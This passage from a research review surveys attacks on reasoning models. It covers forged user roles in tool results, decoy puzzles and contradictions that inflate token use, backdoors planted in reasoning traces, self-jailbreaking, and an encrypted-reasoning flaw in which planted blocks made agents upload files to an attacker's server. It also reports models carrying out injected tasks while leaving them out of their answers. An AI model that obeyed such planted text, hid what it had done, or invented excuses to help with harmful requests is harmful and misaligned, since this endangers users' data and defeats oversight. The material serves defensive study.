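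The attacks were also hard for a user to notice. When the hidden text imitated reasoning, the agent's final answer usually didn't mention it, whereas with ordinary instructions the agent almost always warned the user. When the document contained MiniMax's reasoning and the aim was the remote connection, GLM-5.2's final answer omitted any mention of the hidden text in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without. Across eight comparisons, tags made such omissions more common in five and less common in two.

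### Role spoofing and the mix of cues

Although ordinary instructions failed in that study, an attacker may still gain something by posing as the user. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had an attacker do this from inside a tool result. The forgery imitates the layout of a conversation as well as the voice of a user, making it look as if the tool result has ended, the model has replied and the user has asked for something new.

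Chat software marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens. If an attacker types the same characters inside a message, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore always find the true speaker by looking back to the last special token. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this.

They tested six models on office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. They compared how often each model carried out a malicious task for the real user and for the forged one, because models refuse some of these tasks no matter who asks.

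| Model | Real user | Forged user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A ratio near 100% means that the model hardly distinguishes the forged user from the real one. The attack can still fail most of the time, as it did on Opus 5, which did what the attacker wanted in only three of ten cases. In a second test, with tasks that models will readily do for a user, the forged user succeeded 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 98% of the time on five other models, including Opus 5.

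No attack fooled Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios that The Decoder reported on. The two tests used different attacks and settings, so their results don't contradict each other. The results fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking.

The threat model is permissive because the attacker could insert any text into a tool result, whereas AgentDojo normally converts results to a format that alters certain characters. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test under stricter conditions. In AgentDojo's usual format, the ratio was 87% for GPT-5.4, but the attack didn't succeed on Opus 5. In JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratio was 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. So the choice of format can stop a particular forgery, but the attack doesn't depend on unfiltered text.

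To test content and layout separately, the researchers gave models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. One version used misleading content without imitating the layout, and the other put random web text in a fake layout. The fake layout fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. The results change with the wording of the question, so they are at best a rough guide to each model.

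A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why a forgery that combines both cues is so effective. Suppose a model decides who wrote a message from the score

*z* = (1 − *w*) *C* + *w* *r*

and takes the writer to be the user when *z* is positive. *C* measures content and is positive when the words are more typical of users than of tools. *r* is +1 if the nearest role label says "user" and −1 if it says "tool". *w* is the weight on structure. Take a tool result that sounds like a user, with *C* = 0.8. If the label is correct, *r* is −1, and the forgery works only on models with *w* below 0.44. If the attacker adds a fake label that the model accepts, *r* becomes +1 and *z* is positive whatever the weight. A model can resist both cues only if it relies on structure and also ignores fake labels.

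Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn this. Edelman and colleagues trained very small language models on artificial conversations, in which user and tool messages drew on different mixtures of words and the right reply depended on who had spoken. Training had three stages:

1. Pretraining used mostly text with no marks between speakers, plus 10% with marks made of ordinary tokens.
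2. Instruction tuning used conversations with real special tokens. The models then handled clean conversations almost perfectly and resisted fake structure, but misleading content fooled them.
3. Adversarial training added messages with misleading content and rewarded the correct reply. The models learned to resist these messages, but fake structure now fooled them, and the combined attack stayed effective.

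Attention patterns showed that the models used nearby words to identify who had spoken after the second stage, but used the nearest role label, real or fake, after the third. The last two stages contained no fake labels, so relying on every label gave the same results as relying only on real ones, and the data did not favour the second, safer rule.

The same thing happened in a model of realistic size. Edelman and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who said what, each against one kind of forgery, and tested them on forgeries they hadn't seen. The table gives the share of correct answers.

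| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake tokens in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake tokens in other formats | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Training worked very well against the kind of forgery it covered but barely transferred to the other kind. The models learned to answer a question about authorship, but an agent may not use that knowledge in the middle of a task.

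These results take much of the heat out of the dispute over style and tags. Ye and colleagues showed that genuine user or tool tags don't stop text in another style from registering as reasoning. Illendula and colleagues showed that counterfeit tags make such text more effective on some models. Both can be true, since an attacker who adds tags to a good imitation makes two cues agree. Ye and colleagues' own frames point the same way: those that claimed to come from the user, in plain words or in copied chat formats, made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness. Their claim that untrusted text can gain authority by imitation has held up well. The stronger claim that style overrides tags fits the models they probed, but tags had too large an effect on MiniMax-M2.5 for it to be a general rule. (Edelman and colleagues also turned role probes into a detector of role spoofing.)

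### Recovery from altered traces

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, February 2026) reported that a false step inside a model's genuine reasoning trace usually doesn't mislead the model. If models executed what they take for their own reasoning without scrutiny, as Ye and colleagues say they do, such a step should mislead them very reliably.

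The researchers tested nine open models on about 1,150 problems in maths, science and logic, all of which every model had already solved. They cut each reasoning trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered the last step before the cut and let the model continue. The altered step might contain a mistake, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated line of thought. Each model continued from each altered trace eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

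Most models passed nearly every time. Alterations near the start did more damage. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row, with some reasoning between them. A strong model would probably have noticed the false 148 in the calculation with remainders of 147 and 21.

Models seem to recover by expressing doubt. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a trace express doubt about earlier steps. That share jumped just after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also induced doubt by adding the word "Wait" after the altered step. When that step was the start of an unrelated line of thought, this raised the pass rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the step came in the trace. For the other alterations,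 the gain was at most about 3 points.

Models use extra tokens to recover. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, seven of the nine models wrote traces 53 to 167% longer than the originals, and the increase was much larger for the other two. An attacker could use this to waste computation.

Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the whole trace up to the cut without changing its meaning. This introduced no errors, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. The paraphrase removed most of the hesitation, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 8% of sentences and often stopping much earlier. So style matters even inside a genuine trace. A forged rule check that reaches a firm conclusion could suppress doubt in the same way, though none of these studies measured that.

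The experiment differs from the forgery attacks in several ways, most of which make recovery easier. A maths problem stays in the prompt, so a model can redo the calculation and catch a false step, but it can check an invented safety rule only against what it learned in training. Apart from the paraphrases, the altered traces were also correct up to the last step, while a forger supplies a complete argument with a conclusion. Von Recum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to recover from a misleading opening. The scoring also differs, because a model could fail three times out of eight and still pass, while an attacker may need only one success.

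Their test was harder for the models in one respect, because it put the false text directly in the reasoning channel. Outsiders can rarely write there, except through methods such as injections hidden in encrypted traces.

The results therefore count against the idea that models follow their reasoning blindly, but they provide little evidence about refusal, where doubt doesn't always protect a model. In a transcript that Ye and colleagues reproduce, the agent first noted that it wasn't allowed to upload secrets, then followed the forged passage and tried to upload them. Illendula and colleagues saw models conclude that they were probably under attack and still write the protected data into their traces. A direct test would be to insert a false permission into a model's genuine trace on a harmful request, at the same five points, and count how often the model still refuses.

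## Experiments with poisoned documents and training data

In von Recum and colleagues' tests, models usually recovered from irrelevant text in their reasoning traces but often wrote far more in the process. An attacker can cause similar waste by planting a puzzle or a contradiction in a document the model will retrieve. This can multiply the computation used even when the answer stays correct. An attacker who can reach the training data can also teach a model to reason badly whenever a trigger appears.

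*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways a model can waste computation. In overthinking, the model stays on its task and stops normally, but reasons far longer than it needs to. In "unbounded drift", it falls into loops and may not stop. The attacks described here cause overthinking, which is probably harder to spot because the text doesn't simply repeat.

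### Puzzles hidden in web pages

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a decoy problem is hidden in material that an application will fetch, such as a Wikipedia article. The attacker words the planted text so that the model has a plausible reason to solve the decoy before answering the user, but barely mentions the result in its reply. The model works through the decoy in its trace and then answers the user's question from the rest of the page. Because the decoy itself is harmless, a filter for dangerous content would not flag it.

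The best decoys have many small steps that a model can check. On average, three models used 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find much harder. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model has little basis for going back and trying again if it can't verify its steps. For most experiments they used Markov decision processes, problems that involve calculating the long-run value of moving between states that carry rewards.

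The experiments tested nine models with one general-purpose decoy text. FreshQA questions came with a long Wikipedia article and SQuAD questions with a short passage. The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy before and after the attack for six of the models.

| Model | FreshQA tokens | FreshQA accuracy | SQuAD tokens | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
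| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 | 99% → 98% |

The paper's headline figure, a 46-fold increase in token use, is for o1 on SQuAD. The multiple is that high only because o1 normally uses 160 tokens on that task. The decoy adds a roughly fixed amount of work, between 6,400 and 7,300 extra tokens for o1 across the study's five tasks. The number of added tokens is therefore more useful for budgeting than the multiple.

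The attack lowered accuracy more when the questions themselves needed long reasoning. On murder mysteries, eight of the nine models did worse under attack, and average accuracy fell by about six points. The attack is hard to notice in a single answer, but someone who tracks accuracy over many hard questions might detect it.

Kumar and colleagues also had a model rewrite the decoy repeatedly and kept the versions that produced the longest reasoning traces. A decoy refined this way and fitted to the surrounding article made GPT-5 write about 15,500 tokens with no loss of accuracy. It made DeepSeek-R1 write 12,800, but accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and signs of the decoy began to appear in the answers.

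### What the extra tokens cost

Kumar and colleagues give GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, 560 tokens of reasoning cost 0.56 cents and 3,610 tokens cost 3.61 cents, or 6.4 times as much. If an application answers 100,000 questions from a poisoned page, its bill for reasoning rises from $560 to $3,610. With the optimised decoy it would be $15,500. (The whole bill grows by a smaller factor, because the application also pays for about 7,500 input tokens per question with or without the attack.)

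At the reported price of $50 per million tokens and about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question under attack, the same 100,000 questions would cost $19,500 in reasoning on Claude Fable 5. In a free or flat-rate product, the company pays this, and users have no reason to complain as long as the answers are right. The attacker pays nothing per question but can affect only questions that lead the application to the poisoned page.

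Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, since GPT-5 wrote more under attack than o3-mini, and Fable 5 wrote more than Claude 3.7. For the OpenAI models, this trend depends on which model the comparison starts with, because the older o1 wrote about twice as many tokens as GPT-5.

The researchers also tested coding agents by planting decoys in code, README files and skill files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job. Skill files worked best, raising reasoning from 722 to 9,175 tokens in OpenCode (running Kimi K2.6), from 186 to 795 in Codex and from 225 to 622 in Claude Code. The finished programs still passed every test. Claude Code's visible output also grew, from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, because agents sometimes wrote extra scripts to solve the decoy. Its reasoning and output together came to about four times the normal number of tokens, so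 the small rise in reasoning understates the attack's effect.

### Contradictions in a knowledge base

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages in a document collection most similar to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds one passage to such a collection for each question it attacks. The passage makes several plausible statements about the subject and says how many of them are true, but the evidence in the passage contradicts that number. The model can't reconcile the two, so it keeps rechecking, even though the passage contains no puzzle or command.

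They tested 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts and calculate a number.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Multiple | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 | 20.8 | 50% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 6.9 | 57% → 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 24.7 | 54% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 10.4 | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 7.5 | 72% → 81% |

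On a second set of questions, the multiples ranged from 5.3 to 21.6.

The attack probably makes models more accurate because one of the planted statements contains the reference value, which gives the model a candidate answer it might not otherwise have found. This weakens the claim that the attack leaves answers intact. An attacker who doesn't know the right answer would have to plant wrong ones, and accuracy could then fall. A passage that stated the answer without any contradiction would have been a fairer baseline.

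Zhang, Jia and colleagues also had the advantage of writing each passage for a known question, and the retrieval software found the passage every time. They then rewrote its style over several rounds and selected the version that made the target model reason longest on that question. A real attacker would have to guess what people will ask. Still, in tests without the style changes, the contradiction alone caused most of the increase in reasoning, so an inconsistent document might waste tokens even if nobody intended it to.

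### Filters, paraphrases and budgets

Kumar and colleagues tested three guardrails (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), and none flagged their decoys. They then tried two ways of cleaning the retrieved text on the MuSR reasoning problems. Without an attack, the model used 540 tokens and got 60% of these problems right.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
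| GPT-4o keeps only relevant text | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| GPT-4o keeps only relevant text | Fitted to the document | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the document | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrase the document | Fitted to the document | 820 | 40% |

With the general decoy, the filter seems to have kept the puzzle and discarded the facts. With the fitted decoy, it removed both the puzzle and some text that the model needed. Paraphrasing did better, though it lowered accuracy somewhat. However, accuracy also rose from 60% to 100% under the undefended attack, and every figure is a multiple of ten, so the sample was probably tiny. The changes in token counts are more trustworthy than those in accuracy.

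Lowering the reasoning effort helps a little. Under attack, o1 produced 10,180 tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort. But it also used fewer tokens without the attack, so the attack still multiplied the token count by about 14 at the lowest setting.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues mostly tried telling the model to be brief. The table shows the multiples that remained with three such instructions and with a filter that scores how trustworthy each passage is.

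| Model | No defence | "Be concise" | Five words per step | Stated token budget | Trust filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Every defence reduced the cost, but none brought it back to normal. The trust filter lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points on four of the models, perhaps because it sometimes removed the passage that contained the answer. It hardly changed accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2. The requests for brevity raised accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 and lowered it slightly on GPT-5.1.

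A model may exceed a budget that is only stated in its prompt. A hard limit in the software would cap the bill whatever the document contains, but if the model solves the decoy first, the limit may cut it off before it reaches the user's question. The attack then causes a failed answer instead of an expensive one, and Kumar and colleagues warn that users may end up paying for empty replies. They propose setting the budget from the user's question alone, since the attacker doesn't write that part of the prompt. This looks like the most promising idea, although they didn't test it.

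### Puzzles that replace the task

The same methods can also make a model answer incorrectly. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired a maths, coding or logic puzzle with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, such as always choosing option E in a multiple-choice test. They compared these attacks with plain injections, which contained the instruction but no puzzle. The table shows accuracy on a general-knowledge test and a tool-use test with no attack, a plain injection and a coding puzzle, in that order.

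| Model | General knowledge | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% / 89% / 87% | 55% / 53% / 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% / under 1% / under 1% | 50% / 46% / 9% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63% / 50% / 17% | 33% / 34% / 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% / 15% / 23% | 56% / 57% / 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% / 2% / 13% | 56% / 55% / 36% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 75% / 13% / 13% | 28% / 22% / 20% |

On general knowledge, the puzzle usually had no effect beyond that of the planted instruction. The models followed the instruction itself, so this was ordinary prompt injection. On tool use, the plain instruction did little harm to most models, but the coding puzzle lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 41 points and the scores of three smaller models by 13 to 19. Puzzles can therefore distract a model when a plain instruction fails to. On a test of following instructions, some of the damage may come from reaching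 the token limit. DeepSeek-Llama-8B averaged 28,718 tokens with the coding puzzle, and the software stopped it at 32,768.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also examined replies in which the attack had worked. In 75% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and 30% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model did the planted task in its trace but didn't mention it in the answer, which the researchers call "covert compliance". The term may suggest more concealment than there was, because a short multiple-choice answer has little room for explanation and at least one of the planted instructions told the model not to mention the task. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would find no mention of the planted task.

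The paper also reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract. But in its published numbers, the model trained this way does better under every kind of distraction. Two columns may have been swapped, but until someone confirms this, the claim has no clear support.

As a defence, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on about 5,100 examples of good replies to prompts containing distractors. They also trained some of the models on 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad reply. After both stages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under attack rose from 4% to 58% on general knowledge, compared with 84% without an attack. When it had to judge which of two answers was better, its accuracy under attack rose from 6% to 57%. Training on the pairs alone had almost no effect.

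The gains were uneven. Phi-4-mini-reasoning improved by 48 points on general knowledge but only four on following instructions, and DeepSeek-Llama-8B got slightly worse at judging answers. Training also made some models' replies longer. Phi's replies to attacked general-knowledge questions averaged about 7,400 tokens after training on the pairs alone, which barely changed its accuracy, and about 12,100 after both stages. The training and test prompts used the same families of puzzles, so the gains might not carry over to other kinds. Edelman and colleagues found that training against one kind of forged message barely helped against another.

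### Backdoors in the reasoning steps

A fine-tuning example for a reasoning model contains a question, a trace and an answer. A conventional backdoor links a trigger in the question to a wrong answer. An attacker can instead alter the trace and leave the answer correct, so checking the dataset's answers does not reveal the change. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the trace token by token, so it learns to link the trigger to the altered steps.

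Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, sort attacks of this kind into three classes:

- **Associative:** the trigger leads straight to a certain output, or makes the model skip its reasoning altogether.
- **Passive:** the attacker plants a rule or instruction, and the model follows it as it reasons.
- **Active:** the attacker supplies poisoned worked examples, and the model generalises their faulty logic to new questions.

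The classes are defined by what happens to the reasoning rather than how the attacker gets in, so the active class includes attacks that put their examples in the prompt and leave the training data unchanged. BadChain, from 2024, is the best-known early case. It inserts a malicious step into the worked examples, and the model repeats that step when the trigger appears in a new question. Like a many-shot attack, it relies on in-context learning and needs no access to the model's weights. Hu and colleagues report that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to it. They also note that such attacks tend to work less reliably than fine-tuned backdoors, because a few poisoned examples have to compete with the model's existing knowledge.

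An associative backdoor called Breaking of Thought makes the model answer immediately when the trigger appears. This saves the victim money, but it makes the answers less reliable and leaves no reasoning trace to monitor.

BadReasoner is a passive backdoor from 2025 that makes a model reason at excessive length. An attacker can tune its trigger to control how much extra reasoning it causes, and can keep the increase small enough to look like normal variation.

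### BadThink

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for this kind of attack. The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 maths examples. In 30% of the examples, they added an oddly formal request for careful reasoning to the question as a trigger, and put long padding before the correct trace. GPT-4o wrote the padding, which the researchers selected for sounding like expert reasoning without contributing to the solution.

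With the longer of two paddings, the trigger made the 32-billion-parameter model's traces 12 times as long on the competition problems in MATH-500 and 60 times as long on the school word problems in GSM8K. On four GPUs, a typical reply grew from about 300 tokens to 10,000, took 3–5 minutes instead of 5–10 seconds, and used 0.13 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.005.

The researchers also varied the share of poisoned examples and measured the increase in length on MATH-500:

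| Share poisoned | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.3 times | 10.1 times |
| 20% | 17.1 times | 11.3 times |
| 30% | 14.9 times | 12.1 times |
| 40% | 17.1 times | 10.4 times |

The trigger at least doubled the length of the trace every time, so poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning data was more than enough. That was only 50 examples, which an attacker could easily slip into a public dataset, but the experiment doesn't show whether 50 examples would still work among 50,000.

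Liu and colleagues say that the backdoor preserves the answers. This roughly holds for the largest model, whose accuracy changed by at most eight points in the main tests and by 14 when only 10% of the examples were poisoned. But on GSM8K, the trigger shifted accuracy by 82 points for the smallest model and 86 for a 7-billion-parameter model. (Their formula would make these gains, but a gain that large requires a starting accuracy below 20%, so they are presumably losses.) The researchers removed outlying and degenerate runs before scoring, and each test used just 15 questions. One answer is therefore worth almost seven points, so the smaller changes in accuracy mean very little. The large increases in length would persist in a bigger sample.

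To test whether the padding could be detected, the researchers trained a classifier on features such as sentence length and punctuation. It distinguished padded traces from clean ones 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they lengthened traces by repeating the original reasoning instead, it succeeded 89% of the time. A provider could more easily check for similar openings in traces from unrelated requests, which the model may well produce because the poisoned examples all began with the same padding, but nobody has reported trying this.

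Hu and colleagues list defences that work during training, that inspect the model while it generates text, or that use examples in the prompt or the model's own reasoning to look for signs of a backdoor. They judge that older backdoor defences don't do enough against attacks on reasoning, and that newer ones rarely cover more than one type of attack. A hard limit on trace length would restrict the extra reasoning caused by BadThink or BadReasoner, with the same risk of cutting off the answer. It would not stop a backdoor that makes the model skip its reasoning.

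### Self-jailbreaking

Training on data that nobody has tampered with can also damage a model's reasoning about safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, published in October 2025, Yong and Bach report that open models trained on ordinary maths or code problems began to justify complying with harmful requests in their reasoning traces. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, a model might assume, with no basis in the prompt, that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, and then help. The traces often show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

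An audit for poisoned examples would find none, because every example is harmless. The model seems to have learned a general habit of finding a way to complete the task, which is useful in maths but dangerous when it should stop. The invented excuse serves the same purpose as the false permission in a forged rule check, but the model writes it without an attacker's help.

Yong and Bach found that mixing a small amount of safety reasoning into the training data was enough to keep the models refusing harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes an open model for maths or code would therefore benefit from including some and repeating the refusal tests afterwards, even if the dataset contains nothing suspicious.

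## Flaws found in deployed systems

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far against test systems they had set up themselves. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the live services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that let any API customer read reasoning the companies had encrypted, including reasoning in other people's transcripts posted online. All three companies have since blocked the attack, but Anthropic's older models still have weaker protection than its new ones.

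### Why customers hold traces they can't read

An application can send the whole conversation back with each request, so the provider can discard each request after processing it, as some customers require. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request.

A reasoning model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task over several tool calls. A provider that won't store this reasoning or show it to the customer can encrypt it and let the customer store it. The customer returns the encrypted block unchanged with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

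No provider had published details of its method by July 2026, but the blocks look like the product of authenticated encryption. In a simplified form, the provider computes

(*c*, *t*) = Enc_K(*m*, *a*)

Here *m* is the reasoning, *K* is the provider's secret key, *c* is the encrypted text and *t* is a tag used to detect changes. The tag also covers the associated data *a*, such as the model's name, which stays unencrypted. Without *K*, a customer can't read *m*, and any change to *c* or *a* makes the tag invalid.

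An intact seal proves that the provider made the block. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, describes the seal as a way to verify that Claude generated the block. But the seal doesn't prove that the block belongs to the current conversation. If *a* contains only a model name and a version number, the block is valid in every account and every conversation. If *a* also contains an account number, the provider can compare it with the sender's and reject a block from another account.

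### Replays and a timing leak

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, noticed the encrypted reasoning blocks in May 2026 while setting up OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he reports that any change to the encrypted text caused an error, but that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unchanged old blocks even when he sent them in a different session or from a different account. OpenAI also accepted them when he sent them to a different model. He concluded that each company probably used one key for all its customers.

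To test whether the model used a block the provider accepted, Green had one session reason about a social security number and sent the resulting block to a new session on another account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number without being asked for it. But when he told the first session to keep a secret from the user, the model mostly kept it even after he replayed the block elsewhere. He couldn't find a way around this and invited others to try.

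Green also found a leak that doesn't require replaying anything. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. As a user, he then asked the model to do a short calculation if a certain bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. He could infer the bit from the length of the encrypted block or from the model's reply time, which even someone who sees only a chat window can measure. He tested this on a one-byte secret, with ten trials for each of its eight bits.

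He reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications but might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought this was reasonable, though he still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. (Panfilov and colleagues attribute the dismissal to the providers in general, but in Green's own account it came only from Anthropic.)

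### One model reading another's reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues had more success by sending the blocks to cheaper, weaker models. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, and filter requests and replies for attempts to extract it. The weaker models have fewer of these protections but could read many of the same blocks. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 could read a block from Claude Opus 4.8, and a simple jailbreak got Haiku to repeat the contents. The attacker did not have to jailbreak Opus, and the requests to Opus looked normal to anyone monitoring them.

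In early July 2026, any Gemini model in the study could read any other's blocks. The same was true of the Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could read blocks from Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those of the three earlier OpenAI models tested.

Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared lengths. On 120 programming problems per model, they report that the median recovered trace had as many tokens as the provider had billed for, and that between 82 and 89% of the traces came within 5% of the billed length. A matching length doesn't prove that the words match. The private data they recovered from other people's sessions is better evidence, because most of it also appears in the visible part of the same transcripts. A weak model with only the encrypted block could hardly have guessed so many names, keys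 and passwords.

### Private data in published transcripts

Developers often post records of agent sessions online so that others can study or repeat the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face, decoded all 315,320 reasoning blocks in them and used a language model to search them for private information. They report finding 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. About 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the sessions contained private information.

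The headline totals appear to include benchmark runs, in which an agent handles a fictional person's details. From real users' sessions, the researchers recovered 126 credentials (62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private keys), along with 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

Panfilov and colleagues found 704 private items, across all categories, in the reasoning of real sessions. Of these, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them without breaking any encryption. The flaw itself exposed the other 64, though the decoding model may have made up some of them. The researchers expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones, which seems likely, but they tested only published logs.

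Trying to remove secrets can put them in a reasoning block. A developer asks an agent to clean up a project before publication, and the agent lists in its reasoning the keys it has to delete. The developer checks the visible text, finds it clean and publishes it with the block attached. Since the developer can't read the block, the only way to make it safe is to delete it.

Researchers had already seen models repeat private data in unencrypted traces. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), by Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues, found that traces regularly contain sensitive details that the answers leave out. When models reasoned for longer, their answers revealed less private data but their traces revealed more. Wu and colleagues reported a similar split between answers and traces.

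### Stolen reasoning, harmful reasoning and planted reasoning

The flaw also allowed customers to copy a model's reasoning in bulk and use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A trace is useful for this because, unlike an answer alone, it shows the steps to a solution. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. If the blocks came from public transcripts, someone else had already paid to generate the reasoning.

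Decoded reasoning can also contain information that a model leaves out of its answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for car makers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded trace described several ways to steal cars. This is a single example, and the methods are widely known, so it is weak evidence of how much a criminal could gain.

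In the remaining attack, the attacker plants a reasoning block for someone else's model to read. Panfilov and colleagues had o4-mini reason about an instruction to copy all PowerPoint files to an outside server. They attached that reasoning block to an unrelated request for GPT-5.6 Sol to write a script that adds a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

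A second test used the record of a long research task. The researchers inserted a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end and let Opus 4.7 continue the work. Opus kept a file of notes on its methods, as the block directed, and uploaded it to the attacker's server after every change.

An attacker who plants a reasoning block doesn't have to imitate a model's reasoning, as they would when forging it in a web page, because a model wrote the text and the provider places it in the real reasoning channel. A filter that checks the visible conversation will not detect the block. However, the victim has to continue a session that came from the attacker. The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works.

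### Trace inversion

Encryption can't stop someone from guessing the reasoning behind an answer. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a model to do this, which they call trace inversion. According to a summary by Panfilov and colleagues, the three researchers sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and collected its answers and the summaries of its reasoning. Their inversion model turned these into long, detailed traces, which they used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Qwen then solved 76.0% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

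The 7.6-point gain doesn't show how closely the invented traces resemble the real ones, because a small model may learn from any sound reasoning that leads to the right answer. This hardly matters to a competitor whose aim is a better model. A model would probably learn more from real traces, but Panfilov and colleagues didn't train one on the traces they recovered, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

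Researchers looked for signs that someone had already distilled Claude. They gave Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the first 1% of a decoded reasoning trace from Claude Opus 4.8 and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. On 29 of 30 difficult questions, Kimi's answers shared more words and short phrases with Opus's when it was given this opening. On science and maths questions, the average overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The overlap hardly changed for Inkling, another open model.

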